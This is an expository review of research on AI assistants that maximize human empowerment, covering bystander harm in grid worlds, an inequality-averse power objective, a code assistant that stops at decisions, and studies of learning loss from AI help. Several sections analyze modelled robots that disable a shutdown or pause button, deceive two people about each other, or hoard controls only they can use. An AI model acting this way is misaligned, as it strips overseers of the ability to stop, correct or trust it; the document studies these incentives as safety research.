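Assistants that widen people's options have mostly been tested with one person at a time. *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) starts from the example of caregiving, where a robot may share a home with relatives and other carers as well as the person it looks after. The person an assistant serves is its *user*. A *bystander* is someone the assistant affects but is not trying to help.

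Yang and colleagues later built Disempower-Grid, a set of small grid worlds, to study what happens to the bystander. In one of them, the user starts trapped in a corner, and the bystander is in a hallway that only one agent can pass through at a time. The assistant, which maximizes the user's effective empowerment, frees the user by pushing a box to the right, which blocks the hallway and shuts the bystander in.

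The user would have gained just as much if the assistant had stepped aside without pushing the box. The assistant could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but it never did. Helping the user therefore did not require reducing the bystander's options, whereas with Shah and colleagues' linked pendulums, some of the control one gains comes at the other's expense. The assistant shut the bystander in because its objective gave it no reason to prefer the harmless way of helping.

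### Measuring the bystander's loss

Yang and colleagues call this *bystander disempowerment*. It occurs when

J_B(trained assistant) < J_B(random assistant)

where J_B is the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over an episode. The random assistant has the same abilities as the trained one but picks its actions at random.

To estimate a person's empowerment, the program simulates many three-step continuations of each first action the person could take, with everyone moving at random after that action. It then calculates the mutual information between the first action and the person's final position. It gives every available first action equal probability, so a person's habits don't lower the score.

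The resulting numbers are much smaller than the full channel capacity. Suppose someone in a long, empty hallway takes three steps, each one cell to the left or right. If they choose all three, they can end up in any of four cells, which gives 2 bits. If they choose only the first and the other two are random, the first step carries 0.31 bits of information about where they end up.

An assistant can also help a bystander by accident, for example by clearing a box that was in both people's way. Yang and colleagues compare the assistant's actions with random ones and prove that the assistant disempowers the bystander when the losses from actions that help the user but hurt the bystander outweigh the gains from everything else it does.

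For example, suppose the assistant takes ten actions. Three help the user but reduce the bystander's empowerment by 0.4 bits each, and the other seven increase it by 0.1 bits each. The bystander loses 1.2 bits and gains 0.7, so the assistant disempowers them overall. If the other seven actions added 0.2 bits each, the bystander would have a net gain of 0.2 bits, even though the same three actions would still harm them.

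This follows almost directly from the definitions, but the condition doesn't require the two people to want incompatible things. In the experiments, each person received a reward for reaching their own goal, whether or not the other reached theirs. The assistant still disempowered bystanders, whether the two people had the same goal or different ones.

### What happened on 400 grids

Yang and colleagues measured how common the problem was by generating 400 random 5-by-5 grids and giving the assistant different abilities in four conditions. They compared the empowering assistant with a *goal-inference* assistant, which tries to make the user more likely to reach their goal. The table shows the percentage of grids in which each assistant disempowered the bystander.

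| What the assistant can do | Empowering assistant | Goal-inference assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The goal-inference assistant disempowered the bystander more often in every condition. It had information about the user's goal, so a wrong guess about that goal is unlikely to be the reason. An assistant can disempower others even when it knows exactly what its user wants.

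Sometimes the assistant stood on the bystander's goal. In other grids it moved boxes so that they formed a bottleneck or trapped the bystander. Once a bystander is trapped, an assistant rewarded only for the user's options has no reason to let them out, while a random assistant will occasionally do so. The assistant in the last condition could also freeze the bystander in place.

Both assistants harmed the bystander more often when they could pull boxes as well as push them. Pulling gives an assistant a way to undo its mistakes, but these assistants had no reason to use it for the bystander's benefit. Limiting the assistant's abilities was not a good safeguard either. In a hand-designed grid, an assistant that could only push boxes disempowered the bystander about as much as one that could also pull them, and it helped the user less.

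### Why the empowering assistant rarely needed to freeze anyone

The ability to freeze the bystander raised the goal-inference assistant's rate from 58 to 96 percent, while the empowering assistant's rate fell slightly. The difference comes largely from how each assistant predicts the bystander's movements.

The empowering assistant assumes that the bystander moves at random when it calculates the user's options. Such a bystander would only occasionally block the user within three steps, so freezing them adds little to the user's predicted empowerment. The real bystander takes the shortest route to a goal and may enter a hallway when the user needs it. An assistant rewarded for getting the user to their goal can learn that freezing the bystander prevents these delays.

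So the empowering assistant's restraint depended partly on a poor forecast of what the bystander would do. A more accurate model might have given it more reasons to freeze the bystander. By contrast, a better model of the player made Guckelsberger and colleagues' game companion more helpful, because the player was the one it was trying to help.

Even with the random model, the empowering assistant sometimes had enough incentive to freeze the bystander. In another hand-designed grid, where each freeze lasted four steps, it froze the bystander more often as training went on. As the freezing increased, the user's empowerment rose and the bystander's fell. In a cramped space, a bystander who moves at random makes it harder for the user to control their own position, and freezing the bystander removes that interference.

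### Compared with what?

These rates depend on using a random assistant as the reference. A random assistant blocks some paths and clears others, so the comparison doesn't show how the bystander would have fared without any assistant. If the random assistant's pushes often trap people, a trained assistant can do considerable harm and still compare well. A trained assistant that merely ignores a trapped bystander counts as disempowering them if those pushes often free people.

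The reference also changes with the assistant's abilities. A random assistant that can freeze the bystander will sometimes do so, which lowers the standard the trained assistant has to meet. This may partly explain why the empowering assistant's rate was lowest in the freezing condition, and it makes the 96 percent rate of the goal-inference assistant more striking. Because the reference varies, the four rates don't directly rank the abilities by how dangerous they are.

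Researchers who penalize AI systems for side effects face the same choice of reference, which they call a *baseline*. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline. A system driving a car on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing. Doing nothing is usually safer for a box-pushing assistant, but an assistant that stands still in a hallway blocks the way.

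*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) compares three baselines for training such systems:

- **The starting state.** The system has a reason to prevent changes that it didn't cause. An assistant trained this way might stop a bystander from walking into a dead end because their options would fall below the starting level.
- **The state if the system had done nothing all along.** This can lead the system to undo its own work. For example, a robot rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt might put it back afterwards, because the vase would have fallen and broken if the robot had done nothing.
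- **The state if the system had skipped only its latest action.** This removes the incentive to undo earlier actions, including harmful ones.

The bystander in the hallway needed an earlier action undone. Lindner and colleagues give a similar example: a robot opens the front door on its way to the shops and should close it before the wind knocks over a vase. They conclude that none of these baselines encourages useful repairs without also encouraging harmful ones. Yang and colleagues use a baseline to measure harm, which doesn't create these incentives, but a designer who turned their measure into a penalty would have to deal with them.

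### Small rooms and people who can't object

The method for generating grids also affects the rates. The program starts the user in a cell with few open neighbours and puts boxes next to it. It keeps the remaining boxes off the bystander's shortest path and discards any grid where the bystander cannot reach their goal. The rates therefore apply to worlds where the user needs help and the bystander initially doesn't. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that disempowerment requires a bottleneck, which is easier to create on a 25-cell grid than in an open room.

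Empowerment in these grids also depends only on position, and the number of bits lost can be a poor guide to how much the loss matters. If a bystander can reach 13 cells and the assistant stands on one of them, the count falls to 12 and the bystander loses only 0.12 bits of empowerment. If that cell was the bystander's goal, they have lost the only option they wanted, much like the person whom Ruiz-Serra and colleagues gave seven useless switches. The percentages in the table give the share of grids with a loss, not how serious the losses were.

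The simulated people follow fixed rules. They plan new routes when a box blocks the way, but they can't ask the assistant to move it, and the user can't tell the assistant to let the bystander out. In a real home, a relative stuck in a hallway would probably speak up within seconds. People may also adapt in ways that hide the harm, such as staying out of a room when the robot is there. They would then have fewer options even if the robot never blocked a door.

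Assistants based on language models raise different problems. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies in which an assistant designed for one user came to involve other people. Some shared the assistant. Others were *non-users*, who never operated it but whose information or speech it picked up, or whom its actions affected. An assistant might reveal one person's stored data to another, infer something sensitive about a non-user, or mistake a visitor's words for the user's instructions.

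Such cases make it plausible that bystanders matter outside grid worlds, but they can't show how often harm occurs, because Chen and colleagues included a study only if it connected the involvement of other people to a specific risk. Many of the risks also concern privacy, which a measure of how far people can move would not capture.

### Adding the bystander to the objective

The simplest remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's effective empowerment. Yang and colleagues call this "joint empowerment" and credit van der Heiden and colleagues' work on teams. Unlike the team measure of the same name, the sum counts each person's own empowerment separately.

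Yang and colleagues tested the sum on 110 versions of one layout. They varied the positions of the goals and of a key that people had to collect first, and kept the walls, boxes and starting positions the same. An assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 versions. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and the assistant couldn't block it with the box. Because the versions were so similar, they are closer to a thorough test of one layout than to 110 separate tests.

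The summed objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of the 106 harmful versions and had no statistically significant effect in the other 48 percent. An appendix to an earlier version of the paper lists 51 layouts with an increase and 55 without, which would reverse the percentages, but the share is about half either way. Where the bystander's empowerment rose, it was only about 2 percent higher than with a random assistant. The remedy therefore mostly prevented harm and gave bystanders little extra control.

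The sum worked better than Yang and colleagues had expected. However, the user's reward was significantly lower than with the assistant that served only them, while the bystander's was higher. In a layout the researchers examined more closely, both people still had more empowerment and reward than with a random assistant.

Van der Heiden and colleagues' crowd robot gave up almost nothing to protect the people around it, but it had open space to wait in and was pursuing its own goal. In the grids, protecting others leaves a person worse off, and that person may have paid for the assistant. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the assistant should accept this tradeoff, which depends on whose interests it ought to serve.

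### How much should the bystander count?

Adding the two empowerments gives the user and the bystander equal weight, though other weights are possible. Equal weight doesn't guarantee protection for the bystander. If an action raises the user's empowerment by 0.5 bits and lowers the bystander's by 0.3, the sum rises by 0.2 and the assistant takes the action. Equal weight can also reduce the user's empowerment more than protecting the bystander requires. In the hallway, a harmless action would have helped the user just as much, so any positive weight on the bystander would have made the assistant choose it.

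*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) shows that putting a small weight on another agent's reward can have a large effect. In one experiment, two agents in a simulated workshop each need to make a box and leave, and both need the only key to the factory. The first agent learns to maximize its own reward plus a weight α times the second's, while the second follows a fixed routine.

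| Weight α on the second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

If the first agent places almost no weight α on the second, it leaves with the key. Returning the key would lower its score by 1 point but spare the second agent a loss of 90, so it returns the key once α exceeds 1/90. When α is above 1, the first agent also lets the second use the key first. It then loses another 8 points and the second agent gains 8, so their combined score stays the same.

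These are rewards rather than bits of empowerment, but the assistant in the hallway faced a similar choice. Yang and colleagues weighted the user and the bystander equally when they tested the summed objective, so their results don't show how much protection the bystander would keep, or how much reward the user would regain, if the bystander counted for a tenth as much.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues propose another rule that penalizes an agent for leaving others worse off than at the start but gives it no credit for making them better off. This rule seems well suited to an assistant that should serve its user without harming anyone else. The assistant would have a reason not to block the hallway, but no reason to free a bystander who was already trapped when it arrived. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also propose judging an action by its effect on whoever ends up worst off.

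Protecting one bystander can also harm another. In another example from *Be Considerate*, three agents walk to an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden that belongs to the second agent, the gardener. When the first agent gives the gardener a weight of 1, it walks around the garden. When the weight is 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces the third agent to take the longer path too. With more than two people, a designer has to decide how to combine everyone's gains and losses, and Heitzig and Potham propose an objective that penalizes inequality between people.

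## An objective for the power of many people

Yang and colleagues added the empowerments of a user and a bystander, but a sum lets a large gain for one person outweigh another's loss. Heitzig and Potham propose an objective that gives the most weight to whoever has the least power. They also replace channel capacity with a measure of how many goals a person could attain, given how people actually behave. They published a first version in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* and revised the theory in 2026.

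### Counting attainable goals

A goal here is any condition a person might want to bring about, such as being in the kitchen. The robot, which stands for any AI system, has a model of how a person would act if they had each possible goal, including the mistakes they would make. It does not guess which goal they actually have. From the model it calculates C, the chance that they attain a given goal, with a discount for delay. C is 1 if the goal already holds. Otherwise, it is the expected value of C one step later, multiplied by a factor slightly below 1.

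A person's power, in bits, is

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

where the sum runs over all their possible goals. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliable outcomes, and Heitzig and Potham prefer a value of 2. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes then has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. Someone who can attain any of four goals, but each with only an even chance, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

Someone who can choose with certainty among k goals has log₂ k bits, which equals their empowerment if each goal is a separate outcome. The two measures differ when people make mistakes. Channel capacity describes the best use anyone could make of the available actions, while the measure I depends on how the robot expects the person to use them. Swapping the outcomes of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' two-goal interface leaves its capacity unchanged but, if the person doesn't adapt, lowers the sum inside the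 logarithm from 2 × 0.9² = 1.62 to zero.

Heitzig and Potham prove that the formula for I follows from requirements they set out. For example, adding an unreachable goal must not change a person's power, and power across two unrelated areas of life must be the sum of the power in each. Their requirements allow more than one formula for C, and they chose the simplest.

The list of possible goals is a weaker point. Heitzig and Potham require only that every state of the world fulfils at least one goal. If each setting of the seven useless switches counts as a separate goal, the switches still add to a person's power. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the count is distorted when some goals have many more variations than others. They suggest that a robot could weight goals by how likely people are to have them, but the robot would then depend partly on guessing what people want.

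In the only simulation, which is in the 2025 paper, a locked door separated a person from their goal, and every open cell of the grid counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way, so the measure can produce useful help. The experiment did not compare the measure with channel capacity, which would also reward opening the door. It also included only one person, so it could not test how the robot treats inequality.

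### More weight for the least powerful

The robot combines everyone's power into

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over people and ξ sets how strongly the formula favours those with little power. If ξ is 1, a person who can attain n goals with certainty adds 1/n to the sum, and the robot tries to keep the sum small. The table applies this to two people, Ann and Ben.

| Ann's goals | Ben's goals | Their bits added up | P |
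|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 10 | −0.001 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same total, but P is higher when Ann and Ben have equal power. In the third row, where Ann has an enormous choice and Ben has none, P is slightly lower than when each has a single choice between two goals, although the total is five times as high.

Heitzig and Potham prove a general form of this protection. If everyone starts with 1 bit, no gain to k other people can outweigh one person losing their last bit, as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 1, this protects Ben against any gain to Ann alone, but two other people could outweigh his loss if each went from two goals to more than four. To protect one person against gains to a million others, ξ would have to be about 20.

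People with more than one bit have less protection. An assistant that maximizes the sum always takes an action that adds 0.5 bits to a user's power and removes 0.3 bits from a bystander's. With ξ = 1, an assistant that maximizes P also takes this action if both people start with 2 bits, but refuses if the user starts with 2 and the bystander with only 1. In Yang and colleagues' grids, where the user usually started with fewer options than the bystander, an assistant that maximizes P might still accept some loss to the bystander.

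The objective can favour inequality. The 2025 paper considers a robot that divides a resource between two people, where m units give a person m² bits. With one unit to divide, an equal split gives each person a quarter of a bit, and the robot scores higher by giving the whole unit to one of them. With two units, an equal split gives each person 1 bit and scores higher than giving one person 4 bits and the other none. The robot also divides the resource equally if each extra unit adds no more bits than the one before.

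Finally, the robot adds up the results over time. With the simplest settings, each step adds a penalty of 2^(−ηP), and later penalties count for less. The positive number η penalizes periods of low power especially heavily, so a later period of high power may not make up for them. The robot usually chooses actions that lower the expected total penalty, but it doesn't always choose the action with the lowest, because the measure may miss something important about power.

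### Shorter menus, repeated questions and labelled buttons

Because the measure takes mistakes into account, more options can leave a person with less power. Suppose a robot chooses how many options to offer, and each fulfils a different goal. The person picks the one they want with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1), where k is the number of options and β measures how reliably they choose. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, the results are:

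| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Power I | Channel capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 1 bit |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits | 4.32 bits |
| 100 | 7% | −1.05 bits | 6.64 bits |

Heitzig and Potham prove that power is highest when the robot offers k ≈ (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, which is about six here. A robot maximizing channel capacity would offer as many as it could.

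The best number of options is very sensitive to β. The 2025 paper suggests values of about 3 to 7 for people who make mistakes between 0.1 and 5 percent of the time, and the best menu would then have between 19 and about 1,100 options. The best number also depends on the preference for reliability, ζ. If ζ were 1.1 instead of 2, the best menu for β = 2 would have 64 options. If ζ were 1, adding options would never reduce power, so the result doesn't follow from human error alone.

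People's mistakes also give the robot a reason to ask for confirmation. In the model, a person wants the robot to do either A or B and gives the wrong order one time in ten. The robot can promise to act only after receiving the same order several times in a row, starting again if the answers differ. Each answer takes one step, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1 percent. The robot therefore asks once more, which gives it a 0.964 discounted chance of getting the right result, compared with 0.891 if it obeys immediately and 0.958 if it asks twice more.

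By the same formula, the robot obeys at once if the person errs one time in a hundred, and asks twice if they err three times in ten. If they choose at random, it also obeys at once, because their confirmation would carry no information.

The proof assumes that the robot cares only about the person's present power. A robot that also cares about the person's future power has another reason to ask, because an irreversible action takes away the person's chance to change their mind. Heitzig and Potham expect it to ask more often but to obey eventually, because a person whose orders never take effect can't achieve what the orders were for.

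People's beliefs matter similarly. Suppose a robot has one button for task A and one for task B, and the person doesn't know which is which. They have to guess, so they have a ½ chance of achieving either goal, and their power is log₂(2 × ¼) = −1 bit. That is less than the 0 bits they would have with a robot that always does A. If the robot labels the buttons and commits to following the labels, a person who makes no mistakes has 1 bit. Channel capacity is 1 bit with or without the labels. Over repeated presses, the person could learn what the buttons do, as Salge and Polani expected people to learn their robot's responses, but in this example they press only once.

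Heitzig and Potham prove more generally that a robot can do no better than to commit to its best plan at the start. The proof assumes one perfectly rational person, a robot that always takes the best action, and commitments that are binding and fully understood. They concede that a robot usually couldn't explain a complicated plan in full, and suggest that it offer a few labelled buttons that together cover as many goals as possible.

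### When the robot refuses a pause

The objective also affects whether people can turn the robot off. Heitzig and Potham model a robot with a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. One person can attain y goals with the robot's help and x without it, where x and y are effective numbers of goals, not bits. Each enabled button adds one attainable goal, since the person might want the robot paused or destroyed. The robot expects the person to choose to have it paused with probability p at each step, and to destroy it with probability q whenever they can.

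The formulas, approximations and numerical calculations in the proof show that in most cases the robot leaves the pause button on and disables the destroy button. The person loses the robot's help only for a while if it is paused, but permanently if it is destroyed. With y = 100, x = 90, p = 5 percent and a discount factor γ of 0.99 per step, the robot leaves the destroy button on only if q is below about 0.09 percent.

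When x and y are both large, the robot allows a pause roughly if

pγ(y − x) < 1

The button gives the person one extra goal, but each pause takes away y − x goals. The more the person relies on the robot, the larger this difference is, and the lower the expected frequency of pauses at which the robot disables the button.

The approximation understates the effect of heavy reliance, because the objective gives periods of low power extra weight. If ξη = 1, the formulas in the proof give the exact condition p < (x + 1) / (γy(y − x)). For a person who can attain 100 goals with the robot's help, this gives:

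| Goals attainable without the robot | The robot allows a pause if p is below |
|---|---|
| 99 | any value |
| 90 | 9.2% |
| 50 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.12% |

Someone who wants the robot paused 5 percent of the time can therefore pause it if they could attain 90 goals alone, but not if they could attain only 50. They might drop from 90 to 50 by forgetting how to do things that the robot now does for them. Better help from the robot can also make it harder to pause, even if no one loses a skill. If y rises from 100 to 200 while x stays at 90, the limit falls from 9.2 to 0.42 percent.

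The model treats x and y as fixed, so it doesn't cover how a person becomes dependent. But it does show that once the robot has disabled both buttons, it expects to keep running forever, and x no longer affects its calculation. It then has no reason to help the person keep the skills they would need without it.

Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether refusing a pause is undesirable, because the robot refuses only when refusing increases people's power by its own measure. However, the robot relies on its own estimates of x, y and p. If it estimates that the person could attain only 50 goals alone, when the true number is 90, it may disable a button it should have left on. People may most need to pause a robot when its model of the world is wrong. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce a "convenient" but inaccurate model, and they call for independent attempts to find such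 failures.

### Planning for the helper's failure

To correct for dependence, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot plan as if it might break down. At every step, its model includes some probability that it stops acting, temporarily or permanently. They recommend a probability greater than 1 − γ, the rate at which the robot discounts the future, so that a breakdown would typically come within its effective planning horizon.

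Suppose, for example, that a robot can either do everything for a person or spend some of its time teaching them. The first plan lets the person attain 100 goals while the robot works but only 10 if it fails. The second lets them attain 60 while it works and 50 if it fails. If the robot's assumed chance of failing is zero, it chooses the first plan. With the same discount factor and ξη = 1 as before, it switches to the second plan once the assumed chance of a permanent breakdown exceeds about 0.08 percent per step, far below the recommended minimum of 1 percent.

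Teaching also makes the robot easier to pause. If we ignore possible breakdowns during the pause calculation, the limit on p is 0.12 percent under the first plan and 8.6 percent under the second. The correction would therefore reduce both dependence and one of its consequences, the difficulty of pausing the robot.

With the correction, people get less help while the robot works, 60 goals instead of 100 in the example. If the assumed failure rate is much higher than the real one, they may give up a lot to prepare for a breakdown that never happens. Heitzig and Potham do not prove that the correction works or test it in a simulation.

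In a second version, the robot's model includes a small chance that it will become permanently corrupted and start to minimize people's power. This gives the robot, while it still works properly, a reason to avoid arrangements that it could exploit once corrupted. It might also have a reason to leave the destroy button on, since the button could stop it after corruption, but Heitzig and Potham do not recalculate the button model to check.

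### Misled people and switches only the robot can use

They also list several behaviours that they expect but have not proved in general. Some seem desirable, such as following social norms. If people drive on the right and expect others to do so, the robot preserves their power by driving on the right too. Other behaviours are more worrying, and the 2025 paper works through small examples of them.

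In one example, the robot can influence what two people believe about each other. Each person has a single goal and can either cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each has a three-in-four chance of success. If only one cooperates, the defector is certain to succeed and the cooperator has a one-in-three chance. If both defect, each has a one-in-six chance. Each person therefore does best by doing the opposite of what they expect the other to do.

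When both people have correct beliefs, one cooperates and the other defects, and P is −3.32 for ζ = 2 and ξ = 1. If the robot convinces each person that the other will defect, both cooperate and P rises to −1.83, so the robot deceives them both. Inequality aversion adds to this incentive, because the deception helps the person who would otherwise have the lower chance. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the robot when people's beliefs about each other differ from its own predictions.

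A robot may also withhold a dangerous option. In another example, a person can attain 100 goals while awake, and the robot can give them a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill adds slightly to their power, because they might want to take it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot provides the pill only if the chance that they take it is below about one in a million per step. This limit is inversely proportional to the square of the number of goals they could attain awake, so the robot is more protective of people who can attain more goals.

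The objective places no limit on the robot's own power. Suppose the robot opens a series of boxes, each containing ten switches that control different parts of the world. People can read the labels on four of the switches, and only the robot can read the other six. The robot gives people those four and moves on to the next box, because handing over switches they can't use would waste time. After ten boxes, people have 40 switches and the robot has 60. The robot uses its switches only when that would increase people's power, for example by opening the next box.

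Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem, since people gain power too. A robot that planned for its own corruption might count it as one, because the 60 switches do little harm while the robot is friendly, but a hostile successor could use all of them. It might then be worth taking the time to make the switches readable or leaving some boxes closed.

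## Language-model assistants and the user's own control

Most of the robots and game characters discussed so far help or hinder a person by moving themselves or objects. A language-model assistant mostly produces text, such as code, advice or draft messages, which the user is free to ignore. The two objectives still apply. The assistant has influence to the extent that its text changes what the user does, and it empowers the user if the user's own choices then determine more of what happens.

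People may get better results with a language-model assistant than without one, and using it may leave them more or less able to work alone. Whether its developers rewarded it for influencing people is a separate question. For example, a student can hand in better homework and then do worse in the exam after using a system that nobody rewarded for influence.

### Stopping at the next decision

A code assistant suggests how a program might continue, and the programmer accepts or rejects the suggestion. Long suggestions often include a wrong guess about what the programmer wants, which the programmer must then find and fix. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* presents Empower, a method that trains the assistant to write the predictable part and stop.

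The method takes finished programs and cuts each one at a random point. A language model then estimates how probable the real continuation was, token by token (a token is a word or part of one). The assistant learns to produce the longest continuation that satisfies

−log₂ (probability of the continuation, given the code so far) < η

which means that its probability must stay above 2^(−η). Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.40. Multiplied together step by step, these give 0.98, 0.93, 0.90 and 0.36. With η = 0.32 the threshold is 0.80, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer. The model that estimates these probabilities sees the code but not the problem the program should solve.

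If a programmer's next token is the action and the later text is the outcome, the programmer's effective empowerment can't exceed the uncertainty about that token. The limit is 0.47 bits if one token is 90 percent likely and another 10 percent, and 2 bits if four tokens are equally likely. A programmer therefore controls little by typing predictable code. When the assistant writes that code instead, the programmer's next keystroke comes at a point where more is still undecided.

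This is a rough approximation, because it uses an upper limit in place of the empowerment itself and estimates that limit from a single continuation. It also ignores how much a decision matters, so it treats a choice between two variable names the same as a choice between two algorithms if both are equally hard to predict. Unlike the kitchen assistant in Overcooked, this assistant does not plan ahead and only imitates the selected text.

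The researchers expect the method to work for other kinds of writing too. In code, the unpredictable points probably match the important decisions fairly well, but in a letter of apology, even a very predictable stock phrase may be one the writer ought to choose.

### A simulated programmer and eighteen real ones

The researchers trained three small open models on solutions that another language model, Gemma 3 27B, wrote for 4,138 programming problems. Gemma also simulated the programmer in one of the two main tests, so the assistants in that test had already been trained on the programmer's style. In each round the assistant made a suggestion, and the simulated programmer accepted or rejected it and then wrote up to ten tokens of its own.

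The table gives the results on 554 new problems with Llama 3.1 8B as the assistant.

| Version of the assistant | Problems solved | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Empower | 17.6% | 67.0% |
| No extra training | 6.4% | 38.3% |
| No extra training, at most 10 tokens | 6.4% | 64.9% |
| Trained to write the next 10 tokens | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Trained to write the next 20 tokens | 7.0% | 23.1% |

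Short suggestions were easy to accept but did not lead to more correct programs. Training on a fixed length did not help either, so the gain seems to come from where the assistant stops.

Empower also solved the most problems when Llama 3.3 70B played the programmer, though sometimes by a very small margin. With Qwen3 8B as the assistant, it solved 21.8 percent, compared with 19.8 percent for the untrained version limited to ten tokens, both with a standard error of 1.9 points. The researchers don't report how many problems either simulated programmer solved alone, so the results compare the assistants with each other but not with having no assistant.

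In the user study, 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. The assistants were Empower and an untrained version limited to 20 tokens, and participants used them in random order without knowing which was which. Fourteen of the 18 said they would enjoy using Empower more (p = 0.015). Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be due to chance.

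| Per participant or suggestion | Empower | Untrained, at most 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted, per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Participants rejected or ignored more than nine in ten suggestions from each assistant. Multiplying the averages gives about 17 accepted suggestions per person from Empower and 21 from the other assistant, so participants preferred the one that contributed less. This preference fits the idea of leaving decisions to the programmer, though people may simply like shorter interruptions. The threshold was much looser than in the simulations. With η = 4, a continuation needed a probability of only about 6 percent, so the assistant could still make some decisions itself.

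Participants worked without an assistant first and didn't do so again after using one, so the study can't show whether using Empower made them better or worse programmers. The code that a language model can easily predict may be what a beginner needs to practise writing.

### The agent's empowerment or the user's

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* measures the effective empowerment of the language model itself when it acts as an agent, for example by browsing websites. Its method, EELMA, compares predictions of what comes later with and without knowledge of the agent's action, essentially as ESR does for a person's actions.

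Text adds a difficulty because different sentences can describe the same state, such as "the agent is at x=2, y=1" and "the agent stands at 2, 1". A program that counts distinct sentences would treat these as two outcomes. EELMA first converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. On a small grid with reworded descriptions, its typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 for counting distinct sentences.

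The researchers wanted a way to rate agents without writing a test for every goal. In three of four web-browsing domains, the four models they compared earned more reward where their estimated empowerment was higher, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. They found no such relationship in the fourth domain, online shopping, where the difficulty may lie in reasoning about prices rather than reaching the right page.

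Two other cases show how an agent can score well without being useful. In the Reddit tasks, one model left the test site for the real internet in 40 percent of its runs, where it could reach many new pages but not the answers it needed. In a customer-service test that every model nearly always failed, the smallest models invented invalid commands, and the varied error messages counted as outcomes they controlled.

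The estimate also rises when an agent gains new access. In one experiment, the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could use a shop's administration panel. The estimate averaged 0.15 bits when the agent typed a valid password and −0.11 bits when it typed an invalid one. True empowerment is never negative, so the minus sign reflects estimation error. A monitor could use such jumps to flag when an agent acquires new powers.

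None of these numbers describes the user. An agent that logs in to do what the shop's owner asked scores the same as one that logs in and then changes the owner's password. To measure the user's empowerment, researchers would have to treat the user's messages as the actions and estimate how much those messages determine later events. Measuring the agent's influence over the user would require relating the agent's messages to what the user does next.

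### Better with help, worse without it

The clearest evidence on later ability comes from experiments that give people an assistant and then take it away. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, did this with nearly a thousand students practising mathematics. The experiment took place at a Turkish high school, where about fifty classes had four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group used a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, another used a guarded tutor based on the same model but instructed to give hints instead of answers, and a third had no AI.

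The plain chatbot raised practice grades by 48 percent and the guarded tutor raised them by 127 percent. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had never had AI. The guarded tutor largely removed this harm, but despite their larger gains in practice, its users did only about as well on the exam as students who had never had AI. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI were too optimistic about their learning.

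*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in adults after only 10 to 15 minutes. Participants solved problems with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems, which they could skip without penalty.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
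|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few practice problems, but a weak participant with AI could pass this check by copying answers. The second experiment screened everyone before the AI was available, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

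How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, those who mostly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap, although the groups had done about equally well beforehand.

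Some participants who skipped problems may also have been able to solve them but lost the patience to try. The test came immediately, so their impatience may have lasted only a few minutes. Induced dependence would require the loss to last for as long as the help is missing.

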